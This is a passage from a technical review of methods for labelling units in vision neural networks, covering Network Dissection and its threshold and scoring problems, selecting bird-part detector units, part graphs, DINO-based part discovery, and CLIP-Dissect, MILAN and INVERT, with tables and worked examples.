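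Some training choices that barely change accuracy have large effects on the units. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced its number of detectors. Starting from different random weights made little difference to detector counts. Further training on new images can change what a unit detects. After an ImageNet network learned to classify scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their labels, but one that had detected white dogs now detected waterfalls. A label is therefore valid only for the version of the network that the researcher tested.

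A concept's best score matters more than these totals to someone choosing a single unit. Bau and colleagues give the following IoUs on the project's web page for units in three networks trained on Places365.

| Concept | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 14.2% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Dog | 21.6% | 20.3% | 20.5% |
| Train | 29.3% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| Plant | 12.6% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
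| Airplane | 17.2% | 16.4% | 15.0% |

ResNet-152 has far more detectors than GoogLeNet, but its best units clearly outscore GoogLeNet's only for trains. The VGG-16 airplane unit scores 15.0% here, and the one in the 2020 study scores 9.0%. The units are numbered 151 and 150, so they may be the same unit, with numbering that starts at one here and at zero in the 2020 study. Scores from the two versions of the method are not interchangeable.

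### Whether people accept the labels

Zhou and colleagues checked the automatic labels on the Places version of AlexNet. They asked people to describe each unit and kept the units whose descriptions other people confirmed. They then showed raters 15 top images with the active regions highlighted, along with either the automatic label or the human description, and asked whether that wording fitted most of the regions.

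| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| of these, colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

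(Parts, materials and scenes make up the rest of the described units.)

The automatic labels come closest to the human ones in conv5, where approval is 75% for object units and 39% for texture units. The 71% applies only to the 194 units that people could describe. Raters saw only top images, so the check does not cover weaker activations.

Many of the failures occur because the method can only choose labels from its list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect "the corner of a room" but never get a suitable label. People described one conv4 unit as detecting windows, but the method labelled it "chequered". They described another as detecting "horizontal lines", which the method labelled "crosswalk". A unit that detects something narrower than any concept on the list, such as the legs of wooden stools, may score too low to count as a detector.

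Low-resolution maps cause further errors. The last layers of VGG-16 have maps of 14 × 14 values, so neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart in the input image. A lamp post 4 pixels wide fills a quarter of a strip 16 pixels wide, which limits the IoU to about 25% even if the unit responds along the whole post and nowhere else. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but adds no detail. It can also shift the region by a few pixels, because a unit's response may not be centred in its receptive field. These errors lower the IoU most for thin and small objects, but they matter little to a user who only wants to know whether the image contains the object.

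### Moving the threshold

Zhou and colleagues varied the share of values above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. Fewer units had object labels at the smallest share, and more units had labels for colours, textures and large regions as the share grew. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best match for both was "brown". The researchers conclude that a tight threshold is needed to reveal what makes a unit distinctive.

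Part of this shift follows from how IoU is calculated. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, enlarging the active region from 0.5% to 4% raises the highest possible IoU from 0.05 to 0.40. La Rosa and colleagues, who saw the same shift from objects to colours in 100 units, argue that size cannot be the whole explanation because the marked areas for colours and objects have similar average sizes. But IoU depends on a concept's total area over all images, and in Broden the average colour appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491, so size may well explain more of the shift than they allow.

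In their main experiment, they sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found the best label for each range, allowing combinations of up to three concepts. In ResNet18, 93% of the labels in the weakest range were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% in the second range and 1% or less in the top three. Untrained networks produced the same kind of label, so the weakest activations probably carry no specific meaning.

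The middle ranges therefore have specific labels, but these often differ from the label for the strongest activations. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that only about 15% of 128 units responded to related concepts across the ranges. The extra responses from a lower threshold may therefore be to other concepts. The network also seems to use weaker activations. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of its predictions, and masking any one of the five ranges changed 9.7% to 13.8%. This comparison does not correct for the number of activations in each range.

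A fixed share can also fail completely for units with unusual activations. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, built layers whose units output only 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 at more than 0.5% of positions, its threshold becomes 1, so no value lies above it and the active region is empty. With the standard settings, Network Dissection labelled 4 of 25 units in one of these layers.

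Losch and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the best score for each pair of unit and concept. Their score is the average of two IoUs, one for the concept and one for everything outside it, which is meant to reduce the penalty for small concepts. The method labelled 20 of the 25 units. They also tried it on units they had trained to represent a known concept, so the correct label was not in doubt.

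| Concept the unit learned | Best label by plain IoU | Best label by balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's hair | torso (0.07) | person (0.57) |
| Lamp shade | painted (0.07) | shade (0.58) |
| A person's foot | torso (0.07) | person (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07) | wood (0.53) |

All four labels chosen by plain IoU are wrong, though their scores are well above the 0.04 cutoff. The balanced score gives the right label for two units, and for the other two the correct part ranks second, behind "person". These are only four examples, but they show that a unit can pass the cutoff with a label that is not even roughly right. The balanced scores make matches look stronger than they are. A unit that is never active scores almost 0.5 for a rare concept, because it is correctly inactive on nearly all the pixels outside that concept, so 0.53 for wood is a weak match.

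Losch and colleagues also avoid a fixed cutoff. They compute the share of units that pass at each cutoff from 0.5 to 1 and average the results. This makes comparisons between networks fairer, but a user who wants to select one unit still has to decide what score is high enough.

### The best of a thousand scores

Network Dissection scores each unit against more than a thousand concepts and keeps the best score, which tends to be too high because it is picked from so many. If each of 1,197 concepts independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the cutoff by accident, a meaningless unit would still have a 70% chance of getting a label. Concepts with few images are most prone to this error, because two or three chance overlaps can make up a large part of their score. Scenes have only 38 images each on average, and La Rosa and colleagues found that most of the labels the 2017 procedure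 gave to units in ResNet18 were scenes.

However, chance cannot explain most of the labels in AlexNet. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 conv5 units with random mixtures of them, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, even though there were just as many scores to choose from.

A high IoU does not prove that a match is meaningful either. The generic labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in the weakest range had an average IoU of 0.27, higher than for any other range. Large regions often overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover half of every image have an expected IoU of about 0.33, compared with about 0.005 for two regions that each cover 1%. Researchers should therefore compare a score with the one expected by chance for regions of the same size, or with the scores of an untrained network on the same images.

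The standard way to correct for picking the best of many units is to score the chosen unit again on new images. *Net2Vec* (2018) kept the 0.5% threshold but chose the best unit for each of 682 concepts on one set of Broden images and reported its IoU on another. A unit that scored highest on the first set by luck will usually score lower on the second.

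## Picking a unit for a given object or part

Reading Network Dissection's scores by column gives the best unit for a concept, but someone must first outline that concept pixel by pixel in many images. Marking a single point per image takes much less work. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used such points to pick units for 15 bird parts, including the beak and the tail, in photographs from CUB-200-2011. The candidates were the 256 pool5 units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with no further training on the bird photographs.

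### Reducing a unit's response to one point

A pool5 map has only 6 × 6 values, which is too coarse to locate a beak. Simon and colleagues therefore computed a gradient map, which has one value for each pixel of the input image. The value shows how strongly a small change to that pixel would affect the unit's output. If *f*₁ to *f*₃₆ are the unit's 36 outputs and *I*(*x*, *y*) is the pixel, then

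*m*(*x*, *y*) = ∂(*f*₁ + … + *f*₃₆) / ∂*I*(*x*, *y*).

Software for neural networks already computes derivatives like this during training by working backward through the layers. Starting the backward pass with a 1 at each of the unit's 36 positions and a 0 everywhere else gives the derivative of the whole sum, so each unit needs one pass instead of 36. Positive and negative derivatives could cancel in the sum, but the 36 positions respond mostly to different areas of the image, and a small set of experiments suggested that the cancellation is negligible.

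The researchers then reduced each map to a point by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the pixel positions, weighting each pixel by the absolute value of its gradient. One Gaussian can fit the main concentration of high values while the other covers stray ones, so they took the centre of the more heavily weighted Gaussian as the unit's location in that image. If the map was zero everywhere, they treated the part as hidden.

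### Choosing the closest unit

Let *z*ᵢ be the marked position of the beak in image *i*, and *μ*ᵢₖ the centre of unit *k*'s response. Simon and colleagues assume that if unit *k* detects beaks, its centre and the true position differ by a random error. The error follows a Gaussian with the same spread *σ* for every unit and image. The probability density of the marked position is then

*p*(*z*ᵢ | *k*) = (1 / 2π*σ*²) exp(−‖*μ*ᵢₖ − *z*ᵢ‖² / 2*σ*²).

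If the images are independent and no unit is more likely than another beforehand, the best unit is the one with the highest product of these densities over all *N* images. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−*N* log(2π*σ*²) − (1 / 2*σ*²) Σᵢ ‖*μ*ᵢₖ − *z*ᵢ‖².

Only the last sum depends on the unit, so maximising the probability means minimising the squared distances:

*k*\* = arg min Σᵢ ‖*μ*ᵢₖ − *z*ᵢ‖².

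Here is an invented example with three units and two images. Positions are in pixels from the left and top edges.

| Unit | Image 1, beak at (40, 30) | Image 2, beak at (70, 50) | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (43, 34), 5 pixels away | (76, 58), 10 pixels away | 125 |
| B | (40, 30), 0 pixels away | (70, 64), 14 pixels away | 196 |
| C | (10, 70), 50 pixels away | (40, 90), 50 pixels away | 5,000 |

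The rule picks unit A. Unit B is slightly closer on average, at 7 pixels against 7.5, but squaring the distances gives more weight to its one large miss. Unit C comes last because its centre is always 30 pixels to the left of the beak and 40 below it. It may detect feet. Correcting for that fixed offset would locate both beaks exactly, but the rule doesn't allow for offsets, and the same correction would not work for a bird facing the other way.

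A weaker version of the method needs only a box around each bird, without marked parts. One variant counts how often a unit's centre falls inside the box and keeps the units with the highest counts. This follows from a model in which a useful unit's centre is inside the box with probability 1 − *ε* and outside with probability *ε*. Simon and colleagues allow any *ε* between 0 and 1, but above one half the units that miss most often would rank highest. The other variant penalises a centre outside the box by its distance from the edge. Both variants find units that respond to birds, but neither identifies which of those units responds to the beak.

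### How well the chosen units locate bird parts

Simon and colleagues measured error as the distance between the predicted and marked positions, divided by the box's diagonal. With the search restricted to the box, the average error was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for a rival method that copies part positions from similar training images. The error was 0.36 when they chose units from a network trained only on the bird photographs, so the useful detectors came from training on the much larger ImageNet collection.

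The lead over the rival method is narrow and uneven, as some of the parts show.

| Part | Chosen unit | Error | Error of the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat | 208 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Beak | 208 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Nape | 208 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Belly | 171 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Right wing | 73 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Back | 6 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tail | 54 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The chosen units were more accurate on average because they did much better around the head, but the rival method was more accurate for 8 of the 15 parts. Only five units were chosen for the 15 parts. Unit 208 best matched the beak, breast, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes, unit 171 the belly and both legs, and unit 73 both wings. A search for a beak unit therefore returned a head unit, which gives the same point for the beak and the nape. Simon and colleagues conclude only that the network distinguishes the larger regions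 of a bird's body.

Taking the pixel with the largest gradient instead of using the Gaussian mixture raised the average error only to 0.17, and was more accurate for the beak, crown, forehead and eyes.

The positions were also used to identify the species. A square patch around each position was cut out and run through the network, and a linear classifier was trained on the results for the patches and the whole image. The table gives the share of birds identified correctly among 200 species.

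| Source of the patches | Box given at test | No box at test |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| Units chosen with marked parts | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Part positions marked by people | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Units chosen by distance to the box | – | 53.8% |
| Units chosen by counting | – | 51.9% |

When no bounding box was given at test time, units chosen using only bounding boxes gave about two thirds as much improvement as units chosen using marked parts. The results were good for 2014, but two methods published shortly afterwards reached 73.9% and 75.7% by also training the network further on bird images.

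Fifteen positions marked by people gave almost no better species accuracy than the five that the units could provide, even though the patches were not placed very precisely. Each patch covers a tenth of the image's area, so in a square image cropped to the bird, half a patch's width is about 16% of the image's width. The average error is about 23%, so many patches must have missed the marked point without harming the classification. Species accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a unit has found a particular part, since a patch only has to show some informative piece of the bird.

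### Selecting units without marked parts or boxes

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used only the class names of the training images, without the marked points and boxes. They expected units that respond to the same kind of object to do so in a stable spatial arrangement. In photographs of birds seen from the same side, the responses of a head unit and a leg unit will usually be a similar distance apart, while a leaf unit can respond anywhere in the image.

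For each image *i* and unit *p*, they take the pixel with the largest absolute gradient as the unit's position *μ*ᵢₚ. They then minimise

Σᵢ Σᵥ Σₚ *s*ᵢᵥ *b*ᵥₚ *h*ᵢₚ ‖*μ*ᵢₚ − *a*ᵢ − *d*ᵥₚ‖².

Here *a*ᵢ is a reference point for the object in image *i*, and *d*ᵥₚ is the unit's usual offset from it when the object appears in view *v*, such as from the front or the side. The other three symbols are each 0 or 1. *s*ᵢᵥ assigns each image to one view, *b*ᵥₚ assigns a fixed number of units to each view, and *h*ᵢₚ is 0 when the unit's gradient map is empty. The squared distance comes from the same Gaussian assumption, but the offsets now make a unit like C in the example useful.

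Nobody knows the reference points, views, units or offsets in advance, so the procedure starts from a guess and improves one group of values at a time:

1. Place every reference point at the centre of its image, and choose the views and units at random.
2. Set each unit's offset to its average displacement from the reference points.
3. Add up each unit's squared errors within a view, and keep the units with the smallest totals.
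4. Assign each image to the view that fits it best.
5. Move each reference point to the average position that the chosen units imply, and return to step 2.

The procedure stops when the choice of units no longer changes. Because the result depends on the random start, Simon and Rodner ran it five times and kept the solution with the lowest total. They fitted a separate model for each class, with five views and ten units per view, and classified images with the ten units that the models used most often.

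A unit that almost never responds can look very consistent under this objective, because images in which it doesn't respond add nothing to its total. Keeping only the most used units should remove most of these. The objective also doesn't favor covering different parts of the object, so several of the ten units may respond to the head.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Simon and Rodner compared a classifier that used only the whole image with two that also used patches, one from randomly chosen units and the other from selected units. With VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, the accuracies on CUB were 71.9%, 79.4% and 81.0%. Adding patches from random units accounted for 7.5 of the 9.1 points of improvement, and selecting the units added the other 1.6. The gain from selection is still larger than the spread of about 0.6 points between random choices.

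The results vary with the network and the images. The last column shows how much of the total improvement random units did not provide.

| Images | Network | Whole image only | Random units | Selected units | Share due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | VGG19 | 71.9% | 79.4% | 81.0% | 17% |
| CUB birds | AlexNet | 52.2% | 60.3% | 68.5% | 50% |
| Dog breeds | AlexNet | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 42% |
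| Cat and dog breeds | VGG19 | 88.8% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 42% |
| Flowers | VGG19 | 93.1% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 50% |
| Flowers | AlexNet | 90.4% | 90.3% | 91.7% | all |
| 256 kinds of object | AlexNet | 71.4% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 16% |

Selection matters least for the 256 kinds of object, which share few parts. Simon and Rodner do not explain why selection matters so much less for birds with VGG19 than with AlexNet. Perhaps more of VGG19's units respond to some part of the bird, so a randomly chosen unit is less likely to respond to the background.

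The bird figures probably overstate what random units contribute, because the researchers also added features from an estimated box around the bird, which would improve the result whichever units they chose.

Simon and Rodner also used the selected units to choose pieces of the bird photographs to train AlexNet further on. Each piece contained at least three of the selected positions. Accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 66.1% after further training on whole photographs and 67.2% after training on birds cropped with hand-drawn boxes.

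### How many parts have a matching unit

Better classification does not show that a network has a unit for any particular part. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested directly for such units, covering 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They used images from PASCAL-Part, in which people have outlined the parts, and a version of AlexNet further trained for object detection.

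They treated every local peak on a unit's map as a detection and the peak's value as its confidence. The unit's receptive field gives a first box around the part, but this box is always square and far too large for a small part such as an ear. For each pair of unit and part, they trained a simple regression that shifts and resizes the box. A detection was correct if its IoU with a marked part's box was at least 0.4. The table shows the average precision of the best single unit in each layer.

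| Part | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle: body | 87.6% | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| Cow: torso | 62.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Person: head | 33.8% | 44.9% | 58.2% |
| Bicycle: wheel | 49.2% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Cat: ear | 4.9% | 10.7% | 17.5% |
| Cat: eye | 10.8% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Aeroplane: engine | 4.2% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Person: foot | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 16.5% | 17.8% | 19.0% |

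The last layer is best on average but not for every part, so a search for a small part such as an eye should include earlier layers.

These scores overstate how well the units detect parts. Without the regression, the conv5 mean falls from 19.0% to 6.1%. The researchers also tested on images from the network's training set and cropped each one to the object, so they never ran a cow-head detector on a car. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, and this kind of test does not penalise it for the confusion. For large parts, cropping and regression can account for much of the score. The best conv1 unit reached 73.0% for bottle bodies, presumably because a box of the right size is nearly always in the right place when the picture contains little but the bottle.

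Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also used a search algorithm to combine units, about 19 per part in conv5, which raised the mean to 24.2%. They counted a part as having a detector if the combination's average precision was above 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts passed. A combination never scored below the best single unit, so at most 34 parts can have a single conv5 unit that passes. For 71 parts, the combination found more than half of the examples, but often with many false alarms.

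Larger parts tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's size and its average precision. Wheels and people's heads are fairly small but still scored around 60%. Both also matter a great deal for recognising the object. When the researchers blacked out one part at a time, the parts whose loss lowered the class score most tended to have good detectors.

The training task also affected the results. The mean for combinations of conv5 units was 24.2% in the object-detection network and 23.2% in a version trained only on ImageNet labels, but 18.1% in one trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues found that scene training produces detectors for more kinds of whole object, but it is evidently a poor source of part detectors.

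Human annotators found units for more parts than the automatic test did. For each pair of unit and object class, an annotator looked at the ten images of that class with the highest activation and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing in the active region. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a unit. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the use of only the ten strongest responses. For any one class, about 7% of the conv5 units responded consistently to a part, 3% to the background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. Most of the rest had no theme that people could identify.

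The share of part detectors was much higher among the units that most affected the network's class scores. The researchers set one unit's map to zero at a time and found that, on average, only 9 of the 256 units clearly affected the score for a given class. About 40% of those nine responded to a part. The researchers suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who looked at a few striking units, overestimated how common part detectors are.

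### Selecting positions within a unit's map

A unit that is unreliable across the whole image may still be reliable in one area of it. For example, if a unit responds to both noses and paws, a response near the top of a picture cropped to a standing dog probably comes from the nose. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) therefore selected specific areas of individual units' response maps, using as few as three marked examples of a part.

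One method represents an object part as a graph with four levels. The top level is the part itself, such as a sheep's head. The second level contains templates for its different appearances, such as a black head from the front and a white head from the side. Each template has a set of patterns, which make up the third level. Each pattern is a square area on one unit's map, covering about 75 × 75 pixels of the image. The lowest level consists of the single positions inside each square.

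To find the head in a new image, the program picks the best position in each square, preferring high activations near the square's centre. Each pattern has a learned offset from the head, so each chosen position gives an estimate of where the head is. For each template, the program finds the head location that best fits all the patterns, then it keeps the template with the highest total score.

Three examples are too few to show which patterns are reliable, so the program also uses unmarked images of the same kind of animal. It favours patterns that agree with the marked examples, respond often at a stable position in the unmarked images, and lie close to the part. The network, VGG-16, had already been trained further on pictures of that kind of animal.

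In *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) added a way to choose which images people should mark. The program estimates which image would improve the graph most and shows a person its current guess. The person confirms or corrects the guess, and marks the part if necessary. Both papers compared the graphs with the single-unit method of Simon and colleagues on the foreheads of CUB birds, again dividing the error by the object's diagonal.

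| Method | Marked examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | 3 | 0.233 |
| Single unit | 12 | 0.340 |
| Single unit | 60 | 0.245 |
| Part graph | 3 | 0.112 |
| Part graph | 12 | 0.076 |
| Part graph with chosen questions | 10 | 0.063 |
| Part graph with chosen questions | 20 | 0.043 |

The single-unit error rises between 3 and 12 examples, which suggests that the choice of unit depends heavily on which few birds people marked. Anyone using the least-squares rule with a handful of examples should therefore check the chosen unit on other images. With marked points for the whole training set, Simon and colleagues had reported an error of 0.16 for the forehead.

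Choosing the questions seems to help, but how much is unclear. In the 2018 comparison, a graph built from 20 randomly chosen examples had an error of 0.108, worse than the 2017 result with 12 examples. The questions also take more effort than the number of marked examples suggests, since a person answered 112 questions to produce 20 marked birds.

On the heads of 30 kinds of animal, the graph's lead over other methods is smaller. With 10 marked examples, its average error was 0.113, compared with 0.189 for a single unit chosen from 60. Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, reached 0.105 with 30 examples. The graphs are also far more complicated than a single unit. In the 2017 experiments, a template averaged about 4,600 patterns, so the accuracy comes from many weak signals.

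### Part discovery today

Recent methods mostly group the features of a vision transformer instead of selecting units. For each patch of the image, the transformer produces a list of values, one from each unit in a layer. Patches from two birds' wings tend to have similar lists, so a clustering program can put them in the same group without anyone marking the parts in the images.

*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without human labels. The method first separates the object from the background with SAM 3, a general segmentation model. It then divides the object into small regions along visible edges, averages the DINOv2 features in each region, and sorts the regions into a fixed number of groups. None of these steps requires training on the new images.

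The edges matter because square patches don't follow the outlines of parts. Of 26,459 patches on objects, 21.9% contained more than one part, and features became less distinctive near the boundaries between parts. On CUB with 16 groups, using regions instead of patches raised the agreement between the groups and the marked parts from 56.9 to 65.5, where 100 is a perfect match.

Training still gives better results. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) hides 90% of an image's patches and trains a network to restore them from the remaining patches and a small set of learned part descriptions. The restoration succeeds only if the descriptions match the shapes of real parts. The method scored 79.0 on the same test without any labels, ahead of 73.4 for the best method trained with species names.

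Such scores need careful interpretation. When Xia and colleagues removed the constraint keeping parts distinct, agreement on a collection of many kinds of object rose from 33.5 to 55.7 with eight groups, but the method sometimes marked the whole object as one part. The localisation errors in these papers also cannot be compared with those from 2014. Rawlekar and colleagues measure the distance from each group's centre to the nearest marked point, whichever part that point belongs to, and divide it by image size.

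Newer features may make the grouping easier. According to *DINOv3* (2025), DINOv2 fails to find whole objects without labels, partly because of artefacts in its features, while DINOv3's features are "both semantically strong and well localized". Parts are still useful for telling similar categories apart, as they were for bird species in 2014. *Adaptive Part Learning for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) adds learned part detectors to DINO features for this purpose.

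These methods return groups without names. Someone looking for the beak still has to find out which of the 16 groups contains it, and if the method has put the beak and the forehead together, no group isolates the beak. Rawlekar and colleagues suggest naming the groups with a model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

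## Labelling units without hand-marked images

Network Dissection can only label units with names for which someone has already outlined examples. CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021 that Rawlekar and colleagues suggest for naming groups of patches, removes this requirement. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on captioned images made the two lists similar when the text fits the image. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products therefore measures how well any phrase fits any image.

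### Matching activations to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name units from a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image with every word. The result is a matrix *P* with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. The network under study processes the same images. The average of a unit's activation map gives one number per image, so each unit has a vector of activations *q*.
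3. A similarity function compares *q* with each column of *P*, and the best-matching word becomes the unit's label.

This invented example has four images and three words. The numbers in brackets are probabilities, calculated by raising *e* to the power of each similarity and dividing the result by the row's total.

| Image | lamp | room | dog | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp in a study | 2 (0.47) | 2 (0.47) | 0 (0.06) | 9 |
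| Bedroom with a lamp | 2 (0.26) | 3 (0.71) | 0 (0.04) | 7 |
| Bedroom without a lamp | 0 (0.05) | 3 (0.91) | 0 (0.05) | 1 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) | 3 (0.91) | 0 |

The unit's two top images both contain lamps. The product of their probabilities is 0.47 × 0.26 = 0.12 for "lamp" and 0.47 × 0.71 = 0.33 for "room", so the product alone favours the vaguer word. One of the similarity functions, weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), corrects for this:

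score = log *p*(*t* | *B*) − *λ* log *p*(*t*).

Here *p*(*t* | *B*) is the product for word *t* over the unit's top images *B*, and *p*(*t*) is the average of that product over all units in the layer. Suppose the layer has one other unit, whose top images are the two bedrooms. Its products are 0.01 for "lamp" and 0.64 for "room", so the averages are 0.07 and 0.49. With *λ* = 0.6, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, "lamp" scores −0.48, "room" −0.67 and "dog" −2.35. "Lamp" scores highest because "room" fits the other unit even better than it fits this one.

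A fixed number of top images suits some units better than others, so the researchers also tried a softer version, SoftWPMI. It replaces the first term with

Σᵢ log(1 + *w*ᵢ(*p*(*t* | *x*ᵢ) − 1)),

where the weight *w*ᵢ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest. One badly fitting image can then lower a word's score by 6.2 at most, whereas in the plain version it can rule the word out.

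To measure accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of which stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, SoftWPMI labelled 95.0% of the units correctly and WPMI 87.0%. Cosine similarity between *q* and the columns of *P* labelled only 15.9% correctly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. On a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58% of the output units it could be scored on and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's marks.

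Training pushes an output unit to match its class name but does not push middle-layer units to match any label. So two evaluators judged whether the labels of randomly chosen middle-layer units fitted each unit's top ten images. They scored a fit as 1, a partial fit as 0.5 and a misfit as 0.

| Layer, from early to late | ResNet-18, scenes | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
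| layer1 | 0.635 | 0.670 |
| layer2 | 0.635 | 0.550 |
| layer3 | 0.410 | 0.640 |
| layer4 | 0.695 | 0.695 |

The labels fitted worst in the middle of both networks. A larger study with crowdworkers found the same pattern. Its labels had an average rating of 3.57 out of 5, but words picked at random still got 2.61, so raters are fairly forgiving. Both studies used only top images. When Oikarinen and Weng looked at photographs from the top 1% and 5% of a unit's range, many were only loosely related to the label.

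The typical mistake is to name something that usually accompanies the feature. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "underwater" when it probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes. It missed a unit for white backgrounds. Averaging each map discards the position of the response, so the method cannot distinguish a response to the zebra from a response to the grass around it.

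In return, the method is fast. It labelled all 3,904 units in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours. It can also name things that are missing from the images. Using a collection without any birds, it gave the right species to 22 of 59 output units that detect birds.

### Describing the active regions in words

One unit in a scene network responds to grass near animals, which a word list has no entry for. To describe such units, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of what a unit responds to. Its input is the 15 images that activate the unit most, with a mask that highlights the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%.

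MILAN needs no marked images for a new network, but it was trained on descriptions written by people. The researchers paid workers $0.08 per description to say what the highlighted regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, for nearly $5,000. From these, a captioning model learned which descriptions suit a set of regions, and a language model learned how common each description is in general. The captioning model proposes 50 candidates, and MILAN picks one with the WPMI formula, using *λ* = 0.2.

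On networks left out of the training, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for agreement with human descriptions on BERTScore, a measure of how close two phrases are in meaning. Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. For comparison, people's descriptions of the same unit agreed with each other at only 0.17 to 0.27. Better captioning models have added little. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average of 0.382 for its own model and 0.362 for MILAN, with both trained on the same descriptions.

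MILAN's errors come partly from what its training examples lacked. People described one conv5 unit in AlexNet as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN labelled it "noodle dishes". It labelled a unit for sea life "similar color patterns". It also sometimes describes the surroundings despite the mask. For example, it gave the label "athletes" to a unit whose highlighted regions showed the crowd. Many labels are too general. In Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, a version trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus unit "vehicles".

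### Ranking every image by activation

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN both work from a unit's strongest responses. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, proposed a method called INVERT that uses the whole range. It requires images with labels such as "dog" or "truck", but no outlines. For each concept, it takes every possible pair of one image with the concept and one without, and computes the share of pairs in which the unit responds more strongly to the image with the concept:

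AUC = (number of pairs with *f*(with) > *f*(without)) / (number of all pairs).

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. In the invented example above, the two lamp images have activations of 9 and 7 and the other two images have 1 and 0. Both lamp images activate the unit more than either of the others, so "lamp" scores 1. But "room" also scores 1, since all three rooms activate the unit more than the dog does. Such ties are common near the top of the AUC scale.

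INVERT returns the best concept, or a logical combination of several, along with its AUC and a test of whether the ranking could be due to chance. The researchers mostly used 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". INVERT correctly named 73% to 87% of output units in three classification networks, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it was designed for units with activation maps. The two methods were about equally accurate in two networks that assign a class to every pixel.

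INVERT tends to choose labels that are too narrow, because a single class usually gets the highest AUC. Users can set a minimum size for the concept, but this lowers the AUC. For one ResNet18 unit, the AUC was 0.96 for a label covering three kinds of large vehicle, which make up 0.3% of the images, and 0.82 for a broader label covering 1.6%.

Even with an AUC of 0.96, an average photograph of one of those vehicles ranks below about 2,000 photographs without them, in a collection where only 150 photographs show them. Scores for rare concepts are also uncertain. The AUC for a class with 50 images among 50,000 could be off by as much as 0.19 at 95% confidence, according to a formula in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*.

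### Testing guesses with new images

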